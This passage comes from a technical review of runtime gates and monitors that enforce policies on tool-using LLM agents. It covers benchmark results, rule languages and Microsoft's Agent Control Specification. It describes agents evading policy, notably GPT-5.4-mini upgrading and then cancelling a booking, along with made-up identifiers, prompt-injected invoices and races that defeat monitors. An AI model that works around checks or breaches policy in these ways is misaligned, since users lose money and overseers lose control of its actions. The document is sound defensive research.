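4. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule.
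5. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. After a fixed number of attempts, the model receives an error message.

With an open model, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of the model's output. This requires token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal, so with those models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Using the small open model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1 per cent of shop tasks when it discarded only the faulty part and 36.5 per cent when it resent the prompt, which also generated about two thirds more output.

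The solver rejects a call only when no continuation can comply, which matches Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety violation. A rule such as "after opening a file, close it" therefore never blocks the opening. If the model tries to finish while the file is still open, Agent-C marks the run as having ended in error. Kamath and colleagues' proof that completed runs obey the rules covers only runs without that mark. This limit agrees with the theorems on gates, which show that refusing calls cannot enforce such an obligation.

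The main test used τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Another language model simulated the customer. Kamath and colleagues measured conformance (the share of runs that broke no rule) and what amounts to the safe success rate. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each action against the policy written in English.

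| Model and gate | Shop: conformance | Shop: safe success | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no gate | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no gate | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
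| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, no gate | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

A gate can raise the safe success rate because an agent stopped from skipping the identity check can go back, do the check and finish the task. The gain was large for Qwen3-32B but at most 5 percentage points for the closed models. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, even though it broke a rule in about a fifth of its AgentSpec runs.

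AgentSpec also applies exact rules, yet it let violations through. Kamath and colleagues say this is because its rules cannot refer to the records inside tools. But the conditions in those rules are Python functions, which could in principle look up such records. The result therefore reflects both the rules that a rival team wrote for AgentSpec and the limits of its language.

### What 100 per cent conformance leaves out

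Agent-C's perfect conformance score follows almost directly from its design, because it refuses any call that would break the formal rules Kamath and colleagues derived from the shop's and the airline's policies. The score confirms that the software works as intended, but it does not cover any part of the policies that was left unformalised. Even with perfect conformance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about one shop task in five and more than half of the airline tasks.

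The score also depends on what the trace records. Some policies require the customer's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records consent in the trace. If the agent misread a reply and recorded consent that the customer had not given, the run would still count as conforming. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. In his design, ordinary code outside the model must validate the approval.

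For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions, but without a gate it did what the customer wanted in 29 per cent of these shop tasks, and with Agent-C it never did. This result follows from Agent-C's design for harms that the rules cover, but 17 tasks are weak evidence about harms that the rules miss. Even if the tasks were a random sample of such requests, seeing no harm in 17 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 per cent.

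The guarantee assumes that nothing else changes the tools' records while Agent-C is checking a call. Suppose two assistants share an account that has already sent 450 to Ana. If both check the total at the same moment, each can send 50, and the total reaches 550.

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a gate, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

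### Checking a plan before acting

A gate that checks only the next call can let an agent reach a dead end. For example, an assistant might book a non-refundable hotel and then find that every flight would exceed the budget. To prevent this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent makes any calls.

In Soteria, a language model writes the plan as a small program of tool calls and conditional branches. Dafny, the verifier used in the PocketFlow proof, then checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and can try again up to eight times.

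In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking checked that the customer had booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejected the plan because it did not also check whether the customer had already flown part of the journey, which the airline's policy requires.

The agent then receives the plan as a flowchart, which gets shorter as results come in. The agent may depart from the plan, so a gate also tests each call against the rules. If the gate refuses a call, the flowchart shows the agent what it can do instead. If the model never produces a plan that passes every check, Soteria uses the best one available and relies on the gate.

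He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, 164 from a newer version of τ-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks such as managing files and editing documents. Soteria had no rule violations. The table gives the safe success rates for two of the models; Agent Behavioral Contracts is another rule-based monitor.

| Model and tasks | No gate | AgentSpec | Agent Behavioral Contracts | Soteria |
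|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 37.7% | 29.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 20.2% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

The large gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in the shop came mostly from guidance. Without a gate, the model often gathered all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change (23 tasks). With Soteria, the model had a plan that specified which change to make.

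He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan gave a safe success rate of 44 per cent. Verification raised this to 46, a library of ready-made sub-plans to 50, and the gate to 60. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were, in the same order, 32, 32, 38 and 62. Verifying the plan therefore added little by itself. Conformance reached 100 per cent only with the gate.

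These results need some caution because He and colleagues ran each task only once in the main comparison. When they repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, they allowed only three attempts at planning, to save money. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria's advantage in conformance was clearer, at 100 per cent against AgentSpec's 91.2 per cent.

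The team also corrected some formal rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. If the rival systems did not receive all of these changes, the scoring would count violations of rules they were never given.

In one run without a gate, GPT-5.4-mini got round the airline's policy by upgrading a booking to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelling it. He and colleagues say the policy does not permit this. Soteria's gate would have refused the cancellation, but only because the agent had not checked for flights already flown. If the agent had made that check and looked up the upgraded booking, the cancellation would have satisfied both of Soteria's rules on cancelling. Soteria's rules on changing a booking do not forbid the upgrade either, so an agent could use this workaround and still score 100 per cent for conformance.

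Planning also adds expense and delay. Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents and made the tasks nearly seven times as expensive with Gemini 3 Flash. Planning typically took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds a turn, but occasionally about 8. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97 to 43 cents. But the share of those tasks completed, whether or not a rule was broken, also fell, from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent.

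### Limiting privileges and tracking data

One defence against misleading text in emails and web pages is to give the agent only the permissions its current task needs. *Progent* (2025) does this with policies that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. If the user says "Pay the plumber's invoice, up to 300", the policy might allow the agent to read emails and to transfer at most 300 to the plumber's account, and forbid everything else. The gate would then block a payment to anyone else, whatever led the model to propose it.

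A person can write these policies, or a language model can derive them from the user's request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, notes that the guarantee depends on the policies being correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. Progent's tools detect type errors and overlapping conditions, but they cannot check whether a policy expresses what the user wanted. The policies cover only tool calls, so they do not stop text from distorting what the assistant tells its user.

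Changing circumstances are harder to handle. Suppose the invoice says that the plumber has moved to a new bank. A fixed policy blocks the payment, which protects the user if the invoice is false but stops a legitimate payment if it is genuine. Progent can use a language model to judge whether a tool's result justifies changing the policy. But the model reads the same untrusted text that the policy was meant to guard against, and the review warns that the model may loosen the restrictions by mistake.

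CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. In the plumber example, the program might find the latest invoice, extract the amount and pay it to the account in the user's address book. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but it cannot call tools. Text in the invoice therefore cannot add a step to the program.

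The text can still influence values, since a false invoice can contain a false amount. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might require that a payee's account number come from the user or the address book, not from an email. The policy would still allow the amount to come from the invoice, so the assistant still needs the cap.

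Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray also used, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. Some tasks are difficult for CaMeL because the planning model cannot read the material that determines the next step. "Do whatever the email from my boss asks" is an extreme case, because the action depends entirely on the email's contents.

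Soteria's rules can also refer to the origin of data. One requires the amount of a refund to come from an earlier lookup of the booking, so that the agent cannot invent a figure. The rule checks only that the amount depends on the lookup, so a refund calculated as twice the recorded price would pass. Preventing this would require another rule about the amount itself.

### Predicting a violation

A shield uses a model of the environment to plan ahead, because blocking the last step before a violation is sometimes too late. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns its model from past traces instead. It groups situations into a limited number of states and estimates how often the agent moves from each state to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

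Suppose a simulated car can be in three states: at a normal distance from the car in front, too close to it, or in a collision. The traces give these probabilities for each step:

| From | To normal | To too close | To collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| too close | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Let *n*ₖ and *c*ₖ be the probabilities of a collision within *k* steps from "normal" and "too close". Both are zero when *k* is zero, and after that:

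- *n*ₖ = 0.9*n*ₖ₋₁ + 0.1*c*ₖ₋₁
- *c*ₖ = 0.5*n*ₖ₋₁ + 0.3*c*ₖ₋₁ + 0.2

The probability of a collision from the "too close" state is 20 per cent within one step, 26 per cent within two and 28.8 per cent within three. From the "normal" state, it is 0, 2 and 4.4 per cent. If the monitor intervenes when the three-step probability reaches 25 per cent, it acts as soon as the car gets too close. With a threshold of 30 per cent, it would never act before a collision.

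A small error in the estimates can therefore change the decision. If the traces contain 100 steps from "too close" and 20 of them ended in a collision, the true rate could plausibly be between about 13 and 29 per cent. With only 2 collisions in 10 steps, the range would be about 6 to 51 per cent. The choice of states also affects the predictions. The monitor predicts the same risk for a car that has just been cut off and a car that has been tailgating for a minute, because both are "too close". More detailed states would distinguish them, but would leave fewer traces for estimating the risk from each state.

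A shield of the kind Pranger and Könighofer describe calculates the risk assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, whereas a learned chain assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the traces. The latter assumption may fail if the operator changes the language model, someone tries to manipulate the agent, or the monitor's interventions change what the agent does next.

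ProbGuard's designers tested it on household robots and autonomous driving. They conclude that it can improve safety while preserving task performance.

### Rules that hold with a stated probability

Agent Behavioral Contracts (V. P. Bhardwaj, 2026) also uses probabilities, but to specify how often an agent must comply with a formal contract, whereas other systems require it to always comply. The contracts contain hard and soft rules, and an agent that breaks a soft rule can recover by returning to compliance within a set number of steps. Bhardwaj has a commercial interest in the approach.

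For the payment assistant, the cap could be a hard rule, and "send a receipt after every transfer" could be a soft rule that allows three steps for recovery. If the assistant makes a transfer at step 10 and sends the receipt at step 12, it has complied. Allowing recovery suits the receipt rule because a late receipt does little harm, but it would not suit the cap because the assistant cannot take back an excess payment.

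The stated probability of compliance also has to be high enough for the scale of use. An assistant that complies in 95 per cent of sessions breaks a rule in about 50 of every 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that an assistant complies in at least 99 per cent of sessions, a tester needs 299 randomly chosen sessions with no violations. As with Ray's conformal thresholds, the result applies only if future sessions resemble the tested ones.

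In He and colleagues' airline test, Agent Behavioral Contracts raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance from 64 to 90 per cent. With Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, conformance was lower than without a gate, but only by two or three tasks out of 50. Because a rival team ran the tests, the results may partly reflect how it set up the contracts.

### What each rule language can express

Three of the payment assistant's rules bring out the differences between the languages:

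| System | Daily cap | Nothing sent after withdrawal of access | Receipt after every transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | a Python function adds up the transfers | a Python function looks for the withdrawal | a rule at the end of the run can send a missing receipt |
| Agent-C | a lookup in the payment tool's records | a rule about order | a rule about order, checked when the run ends |
| Soteria | a rule that uses a tool to look up the total | a rule about order | a check of the plan, and another when the run ends |
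| Progent | a limit on each transfer, with an update after every payment | an update that forbids sending | not possible, since policies only allow or forbid calls |

AgentSpec can handle the receipt rule if the run finishes, because it can carry out a preset action at that point, much like Ligatti and colleagues' insertion automata. It is the most flexible of the four because a Python function can test anything that a program can compute, but a solver or verifier cannot easily analyse an arbitrary function. Agent-C and Soteria restrict what their rules can express so that they can analyse future calls. Agent-C, for instance, cannot require one call to come immediately after another.

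Whether a system can enforce a rule also depends on which events reach it. Agent-C and Soteria record tool calls in their traces, but a user's withdrawal of access is not a tool call, so neither system can apply the revocation rule unless somebody adds the withdrawal to the trace or to a tool's records.

Ferrando proves more generally that if two histories look the same to a monitor but the rule requires different answers, no monitor with that view can always be right. Suppose a monitor sees the amount of each transfer but not the recipient. Even with a more expressive rule language, it could not distinguish one transfer of 300 to Ana and another of 300 to Ben, which the cap allows, from two transfers of 300 to Ana, which the cap forbids.

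AgenticRV connects different monitors to the same agent, gives each one only the information it needs, and combines their decisions. It does not add another rule language. In a test on a workflow for repairing computer faults, one monitor checked the order and timing of steps, such as whether approval for a repair was recent enough. The other checked where reports were going and whether they contained a secret key. In scripted runs with 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let 2 unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all 6 and blocked none of the safe ones.

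In a second test, Ferrando removed the label identifying which fault each approval belonged to, and the monitor then accepted an approval for one fault as permission for a report about another. When he hid the approvals altogether, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports.

A monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. If it treats a refused transfer as a permanent violation, it will refuse every later transfer.

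Ferrando designed these tests to show how monitors work together, and no language model chose the actions in them. A language model chose the actions in four further runs, too few to estimate how often an agent would attempt something unsafe. Running several monitors at once need not be slow. In his timing tests, a guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight, but these monitors returned an answer immediately without analysing anything.

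## Experiments on whether blocking makes whole tasks safe

Gate designers often report the share of unsafe actions that a gate blocks. The safe success rate is more useful to a customer, and it also depends on what the agent does after each block and on violations that the gate misses.

Suppose the payment assistant works on 100 tasks and proposes 500 unsafe calls along the way. The gate blocks 470 of them, or 94 per cent. The other 30 get through, each in a different task, and the tasks end like this:

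| | Completed the task | Did not complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 20 | 10 |
| Kept every rule | 4 | 66 |

The safe success rate is 4 per cent because the assistant never found a permitted way to finish 66 of the tasks. If it had asked the user for a missing approval and then completed 60 of those tasks, the rate would have been 64 per cent with the same share of blocked calls. An assistant that made each blocked request ten times would raise that share to 99 per cent without preventing any more violations.

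### The verifier tax study

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured both quantities on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. They ran all its airline and shop tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, while another model played the customer. Each model worked in three ways:

- **No gate:** its tool calls took effect immediately.
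- **General check:** the model made a plan, proposed an action and then judged the proposal under separate instructions, which did not include the company's policy.
- **Policy check:** the same, except that the instructions for judging also contained the policy's rules.

The gate could therefore make mistakes, and the same model was both agent and judge. When the gate rejected a proposal, the agent received the reason and could revise. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal took effect anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. GPT-OSS-20B had at most 15 turns per task and GLM-4-9B had at most 30. The experiment ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs.

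An audit script marked a run unsafe if the agent changed records before checking the customer's identity, made an irreversible change without explicit consent, or used an identifier it had made up. The table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No gate | General check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
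| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarise the study by saying that blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed safely and correctly in most settings. Both figures are in the paper, but the 94 per cent figure comes from one combination, GPT-OSS-20B on shop tasks. The summary also suggests that blocking caused the poor results, and the review lists "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate) among the field's principal claims. The table does not support this, because safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 per cent without blocking, and neither check lowered it for any model or set of tasks.

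Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the extra computation for the checks, which required 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

The zeros also raise doubts about the audit. The paper's main example of a good recovery is GPT-OSS-20B with the policy check on an airline task. The judge blocked a refund that the policy did not allow, and the agent explained the policy and passed the customer to a human, which counted as completing the task. But the paper reports a safe success rate of exactly zero for that combination. Either the audit found a violation that the paper does not mention, or the example comes from outside the reported runs.

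### Whether blocked agents look for other routes

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents working around blocks. An agent that still has the same goal may try a method the gate does not cover, such as buying gift cards after a transfer is blocked.

This is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. Its most common violation, the use of made-up identifiers, also happened without a gate, when no block could have prompted it. In one ungated run, the customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent searched for an invented name and postcode, and the test environment accepted them. The judge would probably have approved this search, because its instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues propose preventing such searches with ordinary code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared earlier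 in the session.

Agents struggled after some rejections, but the samples are small. GPT-OSS-20B completed the task after 8 of 25 safety rejections on airline tasks and after none of three on shop tasks. In each of the 28 runs with three rejections in a row, the judge gave the same reason all three times, so the agent was repeating its mistake rather than looking for a new route. Across both models, agents completed 21.3 per cent of tasks in runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7 per cent with rejections alone, 13.1 per cent with tool errors alone and 7.7 per cent with both. Harder tasks may cause more rejections, so blocking may not have caused these differences.

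In Ray's paired runs, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was in place. This is more direct evidence that blocking changes what an agent does, though chance may account for part of the result.

Dantas and colleagues also hypothesise that blocked agents might do badly because the examples a model learns from rarely contain refusals. A block would then put the model in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, and these would lead to further unfamiliar situations. In the theory of imitation learning, if a model errs with probability *ε* at each step, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps grows in proportion to *Tε* if mistakes do not compound, but can grow in proportion to *T*²*ε* if they do. With compounding, a run twice as long may therefore contain four times as many mistakes. None of the studies they reviewed tests this hypothesis.

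### How far the result depends on the model, the feedback and the benchmark

Agent-C and Soteria, by contrast, raised the safe success rate in their designers' tests on τ-bench. Each roughly doubled the rate on retail tasks with one model, though Agent-C's gains with stronger models were small. These rates cannot be compared with those in Sah and colleagues' table because each team checked different rules, but the gains show that blocking does not always lead to a low safe success rate.

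Agent-C and Soteria differ from the verifier tax study in two ways that probably help explain the gains. They apply exact rules, while the gate in that study was a small model judging its own proposals. They also give the agent more help after a refusal, since Agent-C has the model generate another call and Soteria shows it which steps are still permitted. Most of the models tested with them were also stronger. Nobody has yet varied the feedback while keeping the model, rules and tasks the same, so the contribution of each difference is unknown.

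In Kamath and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-32B on shop tasks, DynaGuard, a language-model judge, roughly doubled the share of runs that broke no rule but cut the safe success rate by more than half. This is better evidence than the verifier tax study that blocking involves a trade-off, although the team has a rival product to promote.

Allowing more turns did not help the small models much. In separate runs on shop tasks, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30, and completion rose from 3.2 to 5.2 per cent. Raising the limit to 80 brought no further gain. The same model had completed about 21 per cent of shop tasks in the main experiment. They say the two sets of runs are not directly comparable because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but a gap this large suggests that the results are sensitive to details of the set-up.

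Other benchmarks provide only indirect evidence. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of web, mobile and robot tasks in which the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while keeping every safety constraint. No gate blocked the agent's actions, so the result does not show whether blocking makes safe completion harder. Dantas and colleagues also report that ProbGuard, which predicts violations from past traces, cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent while the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of tasks. No study in their review compares a predictive monitor with strict blocking on the same tasks.

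### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested formal rules on recorded traces, without running any agent. They replayed the traces through MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time. The traces came from AgentDojo, where the agent was GPT-4o; STAC, a set of multi-step attacks in which each step looks harmless; and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

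Each of the five general rules requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings. A program sorts tools into these types by looking for keywords in their names.

| Recordings | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 runs |
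| STAC | 71.8% of 483 attacks | none in the set |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 records | 16.3% of 270 records |

The rules did poorly on R-Judge because much of the harm there comes from the meaning of text, as in unsafe advice, and cannot be detected from the order of tool calls.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of ordinary runs. This happens because AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. The traces therefore contain no approvals, and the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer, as a simple list of forbidden keywords would. Results also varied with how the tools were sorted. Across four versions of the sorting, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent and false alarms from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent.

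A narrower rule, which used more of the trace, flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's structured records. Compared with the general rule on transfers, it cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44 to 24 per cent, but also cut detection from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from only 25 ordinary runs. Across 700 ordinary runs pooled over many models, the narrower rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged. It could not have flagged any new ones, because every transfer it flags also breaks the general rule.

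Such a rule depends on reliable records, and an attacker who can write text that the monitor reads as an account record can make an unknown payee look familiar. Kekatos and colleagues therefore changed the monitor to accept payees only from replies to lookups that the agent had requested. This stopped the attacks they tried. On traces without such an attack, the original and revised monitors gave identical results, including detections and false alarms, so an ordinary benchmark could not have shown which was safer.

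Existing benchmarks lack some of the information needed to test monitors. In 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything, compared with 0.6 per cent of STAC's attacks. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure how many attacks a monitor detects. None of the three replayed collections records real times, so researchers cannot use them to test requirements such as a receipt within 24 hours. Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including the time, the approval, the source of the data and the state before and after.

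Replay cannot show how an agent would respond to a block, because the recorded agent was never blocked. In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. A gate might have ended the attack at that point, or the agent might have reached the same result by steps that no rule covers. Nor does a false alarm in a replay necessarily mean a failed task, since a blocked agent might ask for approval and carry on. Attacks succeeded in 28.9 per cent of the attacked runs in the original recordings, and in 8.6 per cent they succeeded without being flagged. Kekatos and colleagues caution that this does not mean a gate would reduce attack success to 8.6 per cent. Ray makes the same point in theory with two hypothetical systems that have identical logs but respond differently to blocking.

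### When evaluators disagree

A safe success rate also depends on who or what decides that a task was completed correctly and safely. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four ways of deciding on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, worked on 50 airline and 40 shop tasks, with and without gates, for a total of 2,160 runs. The evaluators were:

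- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database and the required actions with a correct answer;
- a language model that reads the conversation and the tool calls;
- the same language model with the company's policy added;
- a simple check of whether the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or left it alone when the task called for one.

When the first language-model judge was given the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the benchmark had failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, including one in which the agent cancelled a reservation in breach of the policy but the conversation ended politely.

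Im and a colleague also labelled 120 runs by hand and found 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. A stronger model passed 6 of them without the policy. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

The simple check also caught all 11, but this was guaranteed because the 11 included only runs in which the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the check detects. A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly changed the database or wrongly left it unchanged. The benchmark's scoring caught 40 of these, the simple check 24, and the GPT-4.1 mini judges between 6 and 9. To use the simple check, a company would also need to know in advance whether each task calls for a change, which it may not know when handling real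 requests.

People found compliance hard to judge too. Even after agreeing on a clearer criterion, the two annotators disagreed about whether the agent had complied with the policy in about a quarter of the runs. None of the four evaluators matched the final human labels for compliance better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

The gates in this study had no statistically significant effect on forbidden changes. Without them, the agents made such changes in 11.1 per cent of runs overall (19.3 per cent on airline tasks and 0.8 per cent on shop tasks). Im added three gates in turn. The first checked each proposed change but let it proceed even if it failed the check. The second let the agent revise up to twice, after which the last version went ahead. Only the third could block a change, by ending the run. The first two would therefore not count as enforcement in the strict sense.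 The shop tasks also had almost no forbidden changes to prevent.

The traces suggest that the gates performed poorly partly because they read a summary of the evidence that left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. This explains why they rejected valid requests better than it explains why they allowed forbidden changes.

These findings are also relevant to the verifier tax study, in which Sah and colleagues cross-checked their audit script with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that was also one of the agents being tested. Agreement between the script and such a judge is weak evidence that the script was right.

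### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for the field's main claims with GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers use. Every claim started at "high" and could fall through "moderate" and "low" to "very low". It lost one level for each of four weaknesses: flaws in the studies, such as unreleased code or results for only one family of models; conflicting results; tests in narrow or simulated settings; and imprecision, for example because only one study supports the claim. Seven of the nine claims fell to "very low" because of flawed studies, narrow settings and imprecision. That rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, not that the claim is false.

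The other two claims received a "moderate" rating. The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark from 2024, which is weak evidence about current models. The second is that language models write well-formed temporal-logic formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, though these formulas may still be incorrect.

The grades are generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", but Dantas and colleagues started at "high" because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They advise readers who prefer to start at "low" to lower every grade by one level. But "low" is two levels below "high", so starting there would put all nine claims at "very low". The grade for the verifier tax has a more basic problem, because it rates the certainty of a reduction that the study did not find.

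The review itself has weaknesses in how it selected studies. One person chose the 38 studies from 71 search results and did not keep the individual records. In September 2026, that person and two co-authors repeated the search and independently screened the 37 results by title and abstract. All three agreed on 32, which suggests that the criteria were reasonably clear. But the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, and all three reviewers, including the one who had first accepted them, rejected 3 of those 13. They also found 11 relevant studies that the review had missed, 10 of which were available at the time of the first search. The missed studies included GuardAgent, in which one agent checks another's actions. Dantas and colleagues disclosed the missing studies but did not add them to the review, so its grades do not reflect them.

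## Enforcement in deployed systems

Companies now sell gates that work much like the research prototypes, but they publish more about the products' design than about their effectiveness. Many agents may have no such gate. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) claimed that most agents in production relied on either a warning in their own instructions or a hand-made list of permitted actions to resist planted instructions. Microsoft was announcing an alternative, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

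### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) in June 2026, along with free software that implements it. ACS puts an agent's rules in a file called a manifest, so a security team can review them in one place and reuse them when developers change the agent's framework.

The manifest names the policies, describes the tools and sets the points at which the software consults each policy. It can use eight points: when the agent starts or shuts down, when input arrives, before and after each call to the language model, before and after each tool call, and before the final output leaves the agent. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the documentation for the version in its Agent Governance Toolkit, lists five verdicts that a policy can return:

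- **Allow:** the action may go ahead.
- **Warn:** the action may go ahead, but the software records or displays a warning.
- **Deny:** the action must not go ahead.
- **Escalate:** a person or another approval system must decide.
- **Transform:** the action may go ahead in a changed form, for example with a secret removed.

Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict. But those inputs can include a score from a classifier or a language model, so a rule about personal data still depends on a model that can make mistakes.

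In June 2026 this version was still a public preview, and Microsoft warned that it might change. Its documentation includes endorsements from companies such as IBM and KPMG, which had tried ACS privately, but no figures for how many agents use it or how many actions it has blocked.

### One email through the gate

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a gate around an email tool. The main rule is written in Rego, an existing policy language, and a shortened version looks like this:

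```
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "outside_recipient"} if {
    input.tool.name == "send_email"
    input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
    endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.net")
}
```

The three lines inside the braces are conditions, and the rule applies only if all of them hold. Suppose the agent tries to send "Hello." to partner@example.net:

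1. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, holds the call and sends ACS a snapshot containing the tool's name and arguments.
2. ACS uses the manifest to find the relevant policy and put the snapshot into a standard form.
3. The policy engine evaluates the conditions. The tool is send_email, the call has not yet run, and the address ends in "@example.net", so the verdict is "deny".
4. The host receives the verdict and does not run the email tool.

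An email to customer@example.com does not meet the last condition, so the default applies and the host sends it. ACS then checks the tool's result before the host passes it on.

The rule blocks only one outside domain, although the tutorial presents it as a block on external recipients. An email to any other outside domain would go out. So would one to partner@EXAMPLE.NET, because the comparison is case-sensitive and email domains are not. A safer last line would be `not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.com")`, which blocks every address outside the approved domain.

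Another rule in the tutorial removes tracking codes by replacing the whole message with a fixed sentence telling the customer that the case is ready. If the original email reported a delay and included a tracking code, the customer would receive false information. The rule is only a teaching example, but it shows that a gate can prevent a leak and still make the task fail.

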